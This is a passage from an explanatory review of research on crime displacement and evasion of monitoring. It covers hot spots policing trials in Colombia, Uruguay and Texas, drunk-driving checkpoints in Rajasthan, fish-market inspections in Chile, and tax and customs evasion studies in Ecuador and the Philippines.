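| Extra patrols, on treated segments | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| City services, on treated segments | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Extra patrols, within 250 metres | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
| City services, within 250 metres | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

The net increase was about 2% of the city's reported crime and was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. None of the four separate effects was statistically significant either. The patrols reduced crime on the treated segments by an estimated 13%, but 39% of the redrawn lotteries gave a result at least that large.

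Property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences and violent crime fell by an estimated 177, but both intervals include zero. The difference between the two had a p-value of 0.071, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

Displacement probably doesn't explain most of the increase on nearby streets. The patrols prevented an estimated 74 crimes, but the surrounding streets had 872 more than expected, or about 12 extra crimes for each one prevented (a weighted displacement quotient of about −12). A thief who leaves a lucrative street might replace one theft with two or three smaller ones to make up his income, but hardly with 12. Chance probably accounts for much of the rise, unless the patrols prevented far more crime than estimated.

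Even this experiment was too small to detect ordinary displacement. If all 74 prevented crimes had moved nearby, the 52,095 surrounding segments would have averaged 0.0014 more crimes each. That is a twelfth of the increase in the table, and even that increase was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with both complete displacement and none.

The estimate also depends on assumptions about how crime spreads. In the main analysis, the researchers considered only whether a street had any patrolled segment within 250 metres. When they counted the patrolled segments instead, each additional one was associated with slightly less crime, but the result was not statistically significant. Two other models, in which the effect fades with distance, estimated more crime nearby, as the main analysis did, but neither result was significant. Under a rule the researchers set in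 advance, they would have left displacement out of the main analysis if the result had been slightly weaker.

Police records also miss most crime in Bogotá. In a survey of about 24,000 people, 27% of victims of offences other than murder said they had reported the crime. People on treated streets and people elsewhere said they were about equally likely to report a future crime, so the patrols probably did not distort the comparison. But an increase in unreported petty theft on nearby streets would not appear in the table.

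Crime fell much more on the 75 segments that received both patrols and city services. The fall was 57% in the 2019 version and 45.6% in the 2021 journal article, according to *Micro Places*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP). By chance, these segments had started with more crime than the others, and in the 2019 analysis the fall was significant only with an adjustment for earlier crime. Blattman and colleagues also estimated that if all 882 treated segments had received both measures, those segments would have had 373 fewer crimes, but the city as a whole would have had 664 more.

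### How the authors' claims changed

In the October 2017 version, Blattman and colleagues wrote that the effects on nearby streets "outweighed direct effects on security". By 2019 they described the direct effects as modest and imprecise and urged policymakers to treat the direction of any effect on nearby streets as uncertain. In the abstract of the 2021 article, they reported no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime but still suggested that crime, especially property crime, moved nearby.

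Their estimate of the reduction in homicides and sexual assaults also shrank, from nearly 100 crimes (8%) in the 2017 version to 60 (5%) in the 2019 version. Both estimates were uncertain. The 2021 abstract does not mention the result, although Tobón told Méndez Beck after publication that these crimes may have fallen by about 5% across the city.

All three versions cast doubt on a large citywide benefit. The 2019 paper ruled out a total reduction of more than 2–3%, and the 2021 article lowered the limit to 2%. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the treated streets accounted for so little crime. Control segments averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. At that rate, the 882 treated segments would otherwise have had about 650 crimes, or 1.6% of the city's total. Eliminating all of them would not have reduced crime in Bogotá by 2% unless the benefits had also spread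 to other streets. The treated streets had looked much worse in the data the researchers used to select them, partly because the police later corrected the locations of many crimes.

### Medellín

*Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* (Collazos, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar trial in Medellín, Colombia, in 2015. The researchers identified 967 hot spots and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. They also used randomization inference and looked for displaced crime both in other hot spots and on ordinary streets.

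Collazos and colleagues found that car theft fell on the patrolled streets, but the patrols had no direct effect on other crimes. They found no displacement. Car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots, and assaults fell on nearby streets that were not hot spots. They estimated that car theft fell by about 11% across the city. The car theft results fit poorly with the view that crimes committed for profit are the ones that move.

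The fall in assaults on other streets is harder to interpret, because patrols did not reduce assaults overall on the streets where officers were working. Patrols may have reduced assaults only elsewhere, but a study that tests several offences in several kinds of place will produce some significant results by chance. Blattman and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of the Medellín study, wrote that it showed no evidence of beneficial effects nearby and that its margins of error were wide enough to include displacement.

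### Montevideo

Uruguay's PADO programme, which began in April 2016, sent patrols to places in Montevideo with many robberies, at the times when robberies were most common. In *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026) divided the city into cells of 200 by 200 metres and measured police presence using signals from officers' radios. The authorities revised the map of patrolled places several times, and the researchers used ten of these revisions to compare cells that joined the programme with cells that never did.

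In the four weeks after a cell joined the patrol area, police presence rose by 48% and robberies fell by 23%. To look for displacement, Cabrera and colleagues used four revisions in 2018 to examine the cells next to patrolled ones. Robberies fell by 0.102 a week in each newly patrolled cell. They fell by 0.010 in each adjacent cell, too little to distinguish from no change. Using all ten revisions gave similar results.

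Finding no detectable rise in adjacent cells rules out more here than it does in Bogotá. The 95% confidence interval for each adjacent cell runs from about 0.039 fewer robberies a week to 0.020 more. Counted across the four revisions, there were 255 newly patrolled cells and 711 adjacent ones. Robberies fell by about 26 a week in the patrolled cells, while the top of the interval would mean about 14 more a week in the adjacent cells. On this rough calculation, displacement into the adjacent cells offset at most about half of the gain.

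The study's main weakness is that officials chose the cells rather than selecting them at random. Cells chosen after an unusually bad period may improve even without patrols. Robberies in the chosen cells had followed a similar trend to those elsewhere during the four weeks before patrols began, which is reassuring, but Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out an earlier spike. The displacement test also covers only the first four weeks of patrols, and offenders may need longer to settle on a new area. Robberies stayed lower for at least six months in cells that remained in the programme, but officials also chose which cells remained.

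Besides adding patrol time, PADO used officers who volunteered, received extra pay and worked special shifts under closer supervision. Another city might not get the same results just by telling its regular patrols to spend longer in targeted places.

### A whole city in Texas

Measuring crime across a whole city avoids having to choose a catchment area. *More than meets the eye* (Tregle, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined seven years of violent crime in three large Texas cities, one of which ran a hot spots programme for two years. It used interrupted time series analysis, which projects the earlier trend forward and tests whether crime departs from it when the programme begins. Violent crime across the city with the programme fell substantially at that point compared with the other two cities. The citywide total would still have included any robberies that moved elsewhere in the city,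 so the fall is evidence of suppression and not just of safer hot spots.

The drawback of this approach is that only one city received the treatment. A new police chief, a gang truce or a change in how officers record crime could produce the same pattern if it happened at about the same time. Montevideo shows how much a citywide total can change for other reasons. In the cells that Cabrera and colleagues studied, average robberies were about 50% higher in 2018 than in 2017, even though PADO was still running and robberies fell in the cells that joined it. Uruguay had introduced a new code of criminal procedure in November 2017, and the researchers could not separate its effects from those of other changes.

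### Why the results differ

Each study could detect displacement only where it looked.

| City | Where researchers looked | What they could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jersey City | Blocks around two target areas | Offenders who moved to another part of the city |
| Bogotá | Streets within 250 metres, with a check at 250–500 metres | Moves beyond 500 metres, and small increases spread over many streets |
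| Medellín | Nearby hot spots and ordinary streets | Moves to distant streets |
| Montevideo | Cells next to patrolled ones | Moves beyond those cells, or to offences other than robbery |
| Texas | The whole treated city | Moves to other towns, or from violent to property crime |

The Bogotá and Montevideo studies looked for displaced crime over similar distances, so distance does not explain why their results differ. Bogotá used 250 metres. In Montevideo, a cell next to a patrolled one extends 200 metres from the patrolled cell's edge, or about 280 metres diagonally. Crime that moved further would raise the count in the comparison areas of both studies, making the patrols look more effective than they were and displacement look smaller.

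Trial size and statistical method do not explain the difference between Bogotá and Medellín. Both trials treated hundreds of streets and used randomization inference, and Tobón and Daniel Ortega worked on both.

The type of offence may matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. Property crime appeared to move in Bogotá, but car theft in Medellín and robbery in Montevideo, which are also committed for gain, did not rise detectably nearby. The Bogotá category includes everything from burglary to stolen phones, and some of these offences may move much more easily than others, but the experiment cannot show which.

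Local conditions could also affect the outcome. Blattman and colleagues note that Medellín has about 60% more police per head than Bogotá and highly organised gangs throughout the city. They suggest patrols may do little to deter crime that powerful gangs control, which would help explain why most offences there did not fall. Gangs' control of territory might also keep thieves from moving to the next neighbourhood, but the trial did not test this.

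The amount of crime on the patrolled streets probably matters more. Before the patrols began, a cell in Montevideo had about one robbery every four weeks, while a control segment in Bogotá had less than one reported crime of any kind in eight months. Cells are larger than street segments, so the comparison is loose, but police in Montevideo had more crime to prevent, and crime there clearly fell. It was not clear that the patrols in Bogotá prevented much crime, so there may have been little to displace. Results from the tenth of Bogotá's streets with the most earlier crime fit this pattern. The estimated reduction there was about a quarter, but there were too few of these streets for the result to be statistically significant.

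Chance could account for much of the remaining disagreement. In one earlier review, the average effect on nearby areas was a fall in crime of 0.104 standard deviations. The 90% interval for Bogotá runs from a fall of 0.110 to a rise of 0.124, so it just includes that average. The Bogotá result is a reason not to assume that benefits always spread, but it does not show that patrols usually move crime to nearby streets. Montevideo provides better evidence about robbery on adjacent streets, and the Texas comparison is the only one of these studies that would have detected violent crime moving across a city.

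Shifting existing officers between streets may also work differently from adding officers. Other research has generally found less crime in cities with more police, and Blattman and colleagues suggest that a larger force may raise the chance of being caught on every street. Bogotá gave extra patrols to only 756 of its 136,984 street segments, so offenders still had many streets where the risk had hardly changed.

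## How offenders learn where and when they are watched

An offender can avoid a patrol only once he knows that it has started and where and when officers work. Until then, police can catch him at his usual place. He may also be slow to notice that the patrol has ended and keep avoiding a street that nobody is watching, which is called residual deterrence. Carvalho and Guerra cite the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, in which most crackdowns reduced offending at first but only some had effects that outlasted the operation.

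### A model of learning

Economists describe this kind of learning as a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines whose odds he does not know, and he can learn about a machine only by playing it. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, apply the idea to drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Each night a driver either stays at home or takes one of three roads. A road is worth

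value of the trip − (chance that a crackdown is on × chance of a checkpoint on that road if it is × cost of meeting one)

The pickpocket in the earlier example knew his chance of being caught, but the driver has to estimate both chances from what he meets on the road. His estimate for each road works like a running tally. If he starts with an estimate of 10% and is as sure of it as if he had met one checkpoint in ten trips, meeting police on the next trip raises it to 2 in 11, or 18%, while a clear trip lowers it to 1 in 11, or 9%. If he were only as sure of that 10% as one trip could make him, a single checkpoint would raise it to 55%.

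A clear trip also makes the driver think the crackdown may be over. He learns about a road only by using it, so he may test one that looks slightly too risky.

Suppose a trip is worth 80 rupees to a driver by his favourite road, 70 by a second road and 50 by a third. Meeting a checkpoint costs him 1,000 rupees on average, allowing for the chance that officers wave him through. Police run two checkpoints a week, on nights he cannot predict. If they always use his favourite road, he meets one on 2 trips in 7, at an expected cost of 286 rupees a trip. Once he realises this, he tries the second road, which is worth only 10 rupees less per trip, and finds it clear. Each further clear trip makes him more confident that police are not watching it. The checkpoints then catch only the drivers who have not learned to avoid them.

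If police rotate the same two checkpoints among the three roads, the driver meets one on 2 trips in 21, whichever road he takes. The expected cost is 95 rupees a trip, more than any of the trips is worth to him, so he stays at home once he knows the risk. But he takes longer to learn it. A driver who keeps to his favourite road needs an average of 3.5 trips to meet his first checkpoint if police always use that road, and 10.5 if they rotate.

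Rotating checkpoints also lowers a driver's risk of meeting one on any given road. If meeting a checkpoint cost him less than 840 rupees, he would keep using his favourite road under rotation, whereas a fixed checkpoint there would at least make him avoid it.

The model also explains residual deterrence. A driver who has stopped going out does not see the last checkpoint, so he must guess when the crackdown has ended. Suppose he has only one road, police check it on 2 nights in 7 during a crackdown, and he has just met them. He goes back once he thinks the chance that the crackdown is still on is below 28%, because his expected cost is then less than 80 rupees. He waits 25 nights if he thinks a crackdown has a 5% chance of ending on any given night, but only six if he thinks the chance is 20%. Drivers who are used to brief crackdowns will therefore return sooner.

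### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee and colleagues tested these predictions with the Rajasthan Police in 2010 and 2011. They randomly assigned 147 police stations to run checkpoints between seven and ten in the evening and kept another 76 as controls. Police chiefs had ranked the three best places in each area to catch drunk drivers. The 75 stations in the fixed group used the best place and, as far as possible, the best day of the week. The 72 in the rotating group moved their checkpoints among all three places on random days. In the main round, the researchers also randomly set the number of checkpoints at one, two or three a week.

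Drivers had little experience of enforcement. Surveyors visited the control stations on 925 nights and saw police running a checkpoint on only seven.

The table gives the changes relative to the control stations, during the crackdown and the 90 days after it.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths | Daytime accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% | +2% (not significant) |
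| Rotating | −35% | −36% (significant only at the 10% level) | +6% (not significant) |
| Fixed | −8% (not significant) | −22% (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |

The rotating and fixed rows cover checkpoints run by local officers. The top row averages over these and the checkpoints run by special teams from district headquarters. The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effects of rotation, but the detailed results show that these are averages for all stations with checkpoints. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the 2019 version of the paper, gives falls of 29–30% for stations with rotating checkpoints.

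Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents significantly more than fixed checkpoints did. The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that fixed checkpoints saved no lives. It also cannot separate the effect of changing places from the effect of changing days, because the rotating stations changed both.

Some of the driving may have moved to the daytime. Daytime accidents rose by 0.0055 a day at each rotating station, while night accidents fell by 0.0116. If the daytime rise was real, it cancelled nearly half of the night-time fall, although daytime deaths did not rise. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that some drivers, drunk or sober, set out earlier in the rotating areas. Drivers in the fixed areas could travel at the usual time by another road. CEBCP suggests that police also hold checkpoints at other times of day.

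The number of drunk drivers caught is more direct evidence of learning. At fixed checkpoints, the number caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of the crackdown, or about one over ten weeks, compared with an overall average of about 1.3. At rotating checkpoints, it hardly changed. It is more likely that drivers avoided the fixed checkpoints by taking other roads than that they drank less, since accidents in those areas did not clearly fall.

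Drivers seem to have learned mainly from their own encounters. The researchers found no sharp drop in accidents in the days after a checkpoint, which should have appeared if news had travelled quickly by word of mouth. They also found no sign that accidents had moved to the areas of neighbouring police stations, which in rural Rajasthan are often far apart.

### The road that nobody checked

In the week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to run one last checkpoint at the second-best place in its area. Police in the rotating areas had worked there before, but those in the fixed areas had not. Compared with the control areas, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in the rotating areas and 32% fewer in the fixed areas, though the 32% difference was not statistically significant. When the analysis allowed for the time since the previous checkpoint, the initial fall in the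 fixed areas was significant, and it faded to zero after about 39 days.

The fixed checkpoints therefore seem to have deterred drivers on a road where police had never stopped anyone, an example of diffusion of benefits. Surprisingly, accidents in those areas did not clearly fall. Banerjee and colleagues fitted the bandit model to the data and estimated that drivers thought they had a 14.5% chance of meeting a checkpoint on the first road during a crackdown, 11.9% on the second and 6.2% on the third. Drivers were fairly confident about the second road but changed their minds quickly about the other two. After meeting police on the first road, they may have avoided the second without testing it, tried the third and found it clear, which could explain why accidents did not clearly fall.

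The explanation fits the results, but nobody counted drunk drivers on the third road in the fixed areas to confirm it. Some of the estimates behind it are also very imprecise, including the estimate of how firmly drivers held their beliefs.

Residual deterrence was clearest in the rotating areas, where night accidents stayed about as low in the 90 days after the crackdown as during it. In the model, this happens partly because a driver who has met police on one road and then on another has no obvious place to check whether the police have left.

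Drunk drivers probably made up 2–3% of traffic on the checked roads, but traffic there fell by far more than that. Some of the other drivers who stayed away may have been avoiding a fine for driving without a licence, and some may have wanted to avoid the delay. Accident figures don't measure the burden on sober drivers who avoid a checkpoint.

### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Drivers in Rajasthan learned where police were, and a market trader who meets inspectors regularly can also learn how they search. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a trial that studied this in Chile, where the government bans the sale of Pacific hake every September while the fish reproduce. Most hake reaches consumers through open-air markets, where the same group of vendors moves between neighbourhoods in a fixed weekly pattern called a circuit. The trial covered 106 circuits and 280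 markets during the 2015 ban.

Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly varied which circuits officials inspected and whether they visited once or several times a week. They also varied the timing, so that some vendors could expect inspectors at the same time on the same days each week, while others got the same number of visits on changing days.

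Inspectors' records could not show how much hake the vendors were hiding, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers, trained surveyors posing as ordinary customers, to try to buy it during the ban. Many vendors had none on display but sold it from somewhere out of sight. The shoppers recorded how vendors did this, and the researchers matched these reports to the inspectors' log to see how each vendor responded after an inspection.

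Inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Inspections on a fixed schedule became less effective over time, as vendors moved their illegal sales to other days and markets. If inspectors come only on Mondays, a vendor who works at a different market on Tuesdays can easily sell hake there.

More frequent inspections also did worse, which is harder to explain. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit makes the vendor think another is more likely and also teaches her what inspectors overlook, such as a cooler at the back of the stall.

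Suppose a vendor earns $11 a day from selling hake and the fine is $200. Selling openly is profitable only if she thinks the daily chance of an inspection is below 5.5%. If she learns to hide the fish well enough to escape a fine in 70% of inspections, at a cost of $1 a day, selling is profitable up to a chance of about 17%. Frequent visits raise her estimate of the risk sooner, but they also teach her to hide the fish, which makes her willing to sell at a higher risk of inspection.

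Fewer inspections are not always better. In the researchers' simulation, frequent visits reduced sales faster than infrequent ones at first, did worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and then did better again. Once a vendor has learned all she can about hiding fish, extra visits only add to her risk of being caught. Chile's ban lasts 30 days, so the middle phase matters a great deal there, but it would matter less for a ban that lasted all year.

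In Rajasthan, by contrast, more frequent rotating checkpoints appeared to reduce accidents further, although the estimates were noisy. A likely reason is that frequent checks backfire when offenders learn from each one how to get through the next, and drivers don't learn how to pass a breath test by going through a checkpoint.

The researchers also tested a campaign aimed at customers. Officials posted about 20,000 letters, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. In the 2019 version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government later expanded it. This kind of campaign has an advantage where displacement is a concern, because a vendor gains little by hiding hake or selling it on another day if customers no longer want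 it in September.

### Short roadblocks in Fortaleza

In 2012 and 2013, the highway police in Fortaleza, Brazil, set up 3,423 temporary roadblocks. A roadblock typically had five or six officers, lasted about five and a half hours and stopped 96 vehicles. Commanders met every Friday to choose the next week's sites and tried to make them hard to predict. Carvalho and Guerra divided the city into small hexagons and the day into six-hour periods. They compared robberies and murders in each hexagon when it had a roadblock and when it did not, in the same period on the same day of the week.

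Violent crime was about 35% lower in a hexagon while a roadblock was there, but this affected only a small share of the city's crime. Carvalho and Guerra calculate that the roadblocks prevented about 66 violent crimes over two years in which Fortaleza recorded about 69,000.

The roadblocks were not randomised. Officers chose the sites, so they may have picked times when an area was quieter than usual for reasons missing from the data. This is less of a concern than with ordinary patrols, because the highway police were mainly trying to make roads safer, and recent crime in a hexagon did not predict a roadblock there.

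In the six hours after a roadblock, crime appeared to rise by about 6% for each hour the roadblock had stood, which would imply a rise of more than 20% for a typical one. Crime then appeared to fall two to three days later. The results do not firmly support the abstract's description of this fall as lasting deterrence. Carvalho and Guerra checked 16 periods after each roadblock and found significant changes in three, while chance alone would produce one or two at the 10% level they used. Taken together, the changes were not statistically significant, and they concluded that there was neither displacement in time nor residual deterrence.

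They also found no movement of crime to places within 1.5 km, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. About 17 other hexagons lie within 1 km of a roadblock. By a rough calculation, if the true effect were at the top of the 95% confidence interval, those hexagons together would have gained more crimes than the hexagon with the roadblock lost.

The effect also depended on how long officers stayed. It was greatest at about three hours in a six-hour period, and the fitted curve implies that a roadblock that stood for all six hours had almost no effect. Carvalho and Guerra suggest that drivers hear about the roadblock and take other streets. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the number of vehicles officers stopped also grew more slowly the longer they stayed.

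### Schedules that everyone knows

Some authorities publish their monitoring schedule, so offenders don't have to learn it by experience. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep particulate pollution below a legal limit. Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of monitors ran only every sixth day, which costs about half as much as running them daily. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates a year in advance.

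Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on with days when they were off. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost disappeared when the county's air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites with daily monitoring, and the gap at other sites disappeared after their monitors were retired.

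Evidence from retired monitors suggests that this gap arose because polluters suppressed some pollution on monitored days and displaced little of it to other days. Monitored days were cleaner than normal, and the other days were no dirtier than normal. The overall reduction was small, since a 1.6% cut on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%. The greater problem is that the EPA judges a county by readings from days that are cleaner than the rest.

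Local governments may have helped create the gap. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less or cut other pollution. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so officials have a reason to care about the monitored readings as well as air quality.

Some of those officials also run the monitors, and an unpredictable schedule doesn't help if they can choose to skip a day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors shut down more often on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

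Like the six-day schedule, a fixed speed camera is predictable. A driver who knows where the camera is can brake before it and speed up afterwards, so a lower speed at the camera does not show that he drives more slowly along the rest of the road. Cameras that calculate average speed between two points are harder to evade, because he has to keep his average within the limit over the whole distance.

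### When concentration beats rotation

Banerjee and colleagues used their fitted model to find the best way to use 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days. They compared drivers who held the beliefs estimated in Rajasthan with drivers who knew from long experience how police ran their crackdowns. For each group, the table gives the length of the best campaign, the share of checkpoints on the most popular road and the simulated fall in drunk driving.

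| Drivers' beliefs | Police announce the start | Length | Share on main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected a crackdown to last only a few days and hardly expected police on the third road. A short campaign on the main road would have confirmed both beliefs. The best plan puts 12 of the 20 checkpoints on the other two roads and runs for more than three months, so that drivers meet police where and when they had thought they were safe.

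Drivers with correct beliefs know how often police use each road and how long crackdowns usually last, but not where the next checkpoint will be. If police do not announce the start of a crackdown, drivers learn that it has begun only when they meet a checkpoint. Police can inform them fastest by using the busiest road every night, but they still need to use the other roads occasionally. In the 20-day plan, each of the other roads has a checkpoint on just one night. Drivers know there will be one, but not which night, and by the model's estimate they dread meeting police so much that a 5% chance is enough to keep them away.

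The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. The estimated cost of meeting police has a margin of error larger than the estimate, and CEBCP reports that an earlier version of the model put the best campaign at 82 days instead of 100. The simulations also assume that police run every scheduled checkpoint, but in the experiment they ran only 63% of those that surveyors visited. When the researchers allowed for missed checkpoints, the simulated fall under the 100-day plan shrank from 67% to 25%.

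Concentration works better if the operation will end before many offenders discover it, or if they already believe other places are risky. It can also work when offenders know exactly where police are but have nowhere good to go, as seems to have been true of many street dealers in Jersey City. Rotation is better for a long campaign against people who learn quickly and can easily switch, such as drivers with three similar roads home. But it works only if the penalty is heavy enough to deter them even when they are less likely to be caught.

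## Changing method to escape what the monitor records

Some offenders respond to monitoring by changing whatever the monitor uses to detect them, rather than committing the same offence in the same way on another street or another day. They can do this because monitors rarely observe harm directly. A tax office sees the figures on a return, and a customs officer sees the value an importer has declared. If offenders change what the monitor sees but continue the harm, recorded harm falls more than actual harm.

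Suppose a government closes part of the sea to fishing and checks compliance by counting the vessels there that broadcast their positions. Many larger vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position so that other ships can avoid them. After the closure, the count falls from 20 vessels a day to five. The missing 15 may have left, or they may still be fishing without broadcasting. Radar satellites can detect a vessel whether or not it is broadcasting. If radar shows 20 vessels before the closure and 15 afterwards, fishing has fallen by a quarter, while the count of broadcasting vessels has fallen by three-quarters.

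The recorded figure depends on two things:

recorded harm = actual harm × share of it that the monitor records

In the example, actual harm fell from 20 to 15 and the share recorded fell from 100% to 33%. Only five of the 15 vessels that disappeared from the tracking data had left, so a third of the recorded reduction was real. Radar misses many small boats, but it detects vessels independently of their transponders. The mystery shoppers in Chile's fish markets served the same purpose, because they could find hake that vendors had hidden from inspectors.

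### Tax notices in Ecuador

A company's income tax depends on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. Ecuador's tax authority, the SRI, can check a firm's reported revenue against what its customers say they bought, and against credit card, customs and bank records. It has less complete information about costs. In 2011 and 2012 the SRI compared these records with old tax returns and emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that appeared to have understated their revenue, asking them to file corrected returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined how the firms responded. The notices concerned past years, so firms could change what they reported but not what they had earned or spent.

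Most firms did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed a new return, depending on the tax year. Some emails never arrived, and the SRI could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive.

The firms that did respond reported about as much revenue as they thought the SRI could prove. For two of the three tax years, the SRI stated its own revenue figure in the notices, and 36% of the firms that amended their returns for those years reported exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. For the other year, the SRI told firms only that it had found more revenue than they had declared. Only 6% of amending firms matched the SRI's figure for that year, and those that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar.

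Firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added, leaving 4 cents as taxable profit. The average amending firm added $86,036 of revenue and $80,184 of costs. Firms must give 15% of profit to their employees and then pay 25% tax on the rest, so without the added costs, the extra revenue could have raised the average firm's tax by about $18,300. Its tax rose by $1,851, about a tenth of that amount. This share is higher than 4% partly because a firm that reports a bigger loss doesn't pay less tax than one that breaks even.

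Carrillo and colleagues had no control group in their main analysis, which compared each firm's return before and after the notice. The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study of crime, because firms rarely revise old returns without a reason. Fewer than 1% of the firms that received no notice revised theirs, and the revenue, costs and tax reported by this group did not change significantly.

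It is harder to tell whether the added costs were false. Carrillo and colleagues argue that the firms were not making honest mistakes. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue, and over half of the discrepancies were larger than $50,000. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the profit margin on the part they added should have resembled the margin they had already reported, but the two were uncorrelated. The item firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify.

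But a firm can hide profit without inventing any costs. The SRI scrutinizes firms whose profit looks low for their revenue, so a firm has a reason to look smaller by understating both revenue and costs. Suppose it earns $1,000 and spends $800 but reports $300 and $200. It pays tax on a profit of $100 instead of $200. When the SRI finds evidence of $700 in revenue, the firm raises its reported revenue to $700 and its reported costs to $600. Its taxable profit is still $100, even though every cost on the new return is genuine.

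Carrillo and colleagues found signs that this happens. In 26% of returns, firms reported lower costs than supplier and import records showed, although many of these firms owed no tax and had little reason to list every expense. The researchers conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably false. They could detect the offset by looking at the whole return instead of just the revenue line, but they had no independent record of each firm's full costs. The SRI would have needed in-person audits to learn how much tax the firms still owed, and avoiding those audits was the main attraction of checking returns against other records.

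The notices therefore raised only about $2 million. Tax collection would have increased by $193 million if every notified firm had reported the SRI's revenue figure for 2009 and 2010 and left its costs unchanged.

### Customs inspections in the Philippines

Importers in the Philippines could also bring goods in by a different route. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a period from November 1989 to February 1992 when the government required goods from nine Asian countries to be inspected before shipment. Private inspectors checked the value of each shipment, which made it harder for importers to reduce their duty by understating that value. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, and some importers split or undervalued their shipments to stay below the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

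Yang used imports from all other countries as the control group because they needed no inspection throughout the period. The table gives each type of shipment as a share of total imports before and after the limit fell. Manufacturers in export processing zones could import materials duty-free, and goods sent to the zones were exempt from inspection.

| Shipments | Inspected countries, before and after | Other countries, before and after | Difference in change |
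|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $500–$5,000 | 5.1%, 3.7% | 1.9%, 1.9% | −1.4 points |
| Worth under $500 | 0.25%, 0.30% | 0.11%, 0.14% | +0.02 points |
| Going to export processing zones | 4.9%, 9.1% | 5.2%, 5.7% | +3.7 points |

In the main statistical analysis, which gave each country and type of product the same weight throughout, small shipments fell by 1.7 points and shipments to the zones rose by 2.7 points. Both changes were statistically significant. With the tiny change in shipments under $500 included, the total share of imports entering by a route that avoided inspection rose by about one point, which was not significant. Yang concludes that the reform may have had no effect on the overall avoidance of duty. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5, so the data are also compatible with other routes offsetting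 only a small part of the fall in small shipments.

Yang's explanation is that the two methods had different costs. Splitting shipments was cheap to start, but every extra batch added packaging and paperwork. Using a zone required an importer to set up there or find a willing firm, after which each shipment was cheap. In a simple version of the model, the importer's gain from either method is

duty owed × share evaded − c × (share evaded)² − fixed cost

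The number c measures how quickly risk and expense increase as the importer evades more. He gains most by evading a share equal to the duty owed divided by 2c.

Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty. The table compares his best result from each method before and after the government makes splitting shipments harder.

| Method | c | Fixed cost | Share evaded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, before | $100,000 | $0 | 50% | $25,000 |
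| Splitting, after | $200,000 | $0 | 25% | $12,500 |
| Zone | $62,500 | $20,000 | 80% | $20,000 |

The crackdown increases evasion by the large importer and reduces it by the small one. The large importer starts by splitting shipments because that gains him $5,000 more than using the zone would. After the crackdown, he switches to the zone and evades $80,000 of duty instead of $50,000. The small importer, who owes only $50,000, would not recover the fixed cost of using a zone, so he keeps splitting shipments but cuts the share he evades from 25% to 12.5%.

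Yang found more displacement for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as the model predicts. For paper products, a tariff ten percentage points higher would have moved an extra 1.6% of imports out of small shipments and a similar amount into the zones. This also suggests that importers wanted to avoid duty and not just the delay of an inspection, since the delay doesn't depend on the tariff. Local informants told Yang that people diverted goods from the zones into the domestic market. But some of the change may have been legal, because a manufacturer that had been evading duty could move its factory into a zone and import its materials duty-free.

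The government lost revenue in either case. Yang estimates that over 15 months it collected $21.9 million more duty because fewer importers evaded it with small shipments, but lost $33.3 million on goods that moved to the zones. Inspection fees brought the net loss to $36.8 million. These amounts depend on the same uncertain estimates, although Yang argues that large changes in the assumptions would not reverse the conclusion. Even if no goods had moved to the zones, the government would have spent about $5 million more on inspections than it gained.

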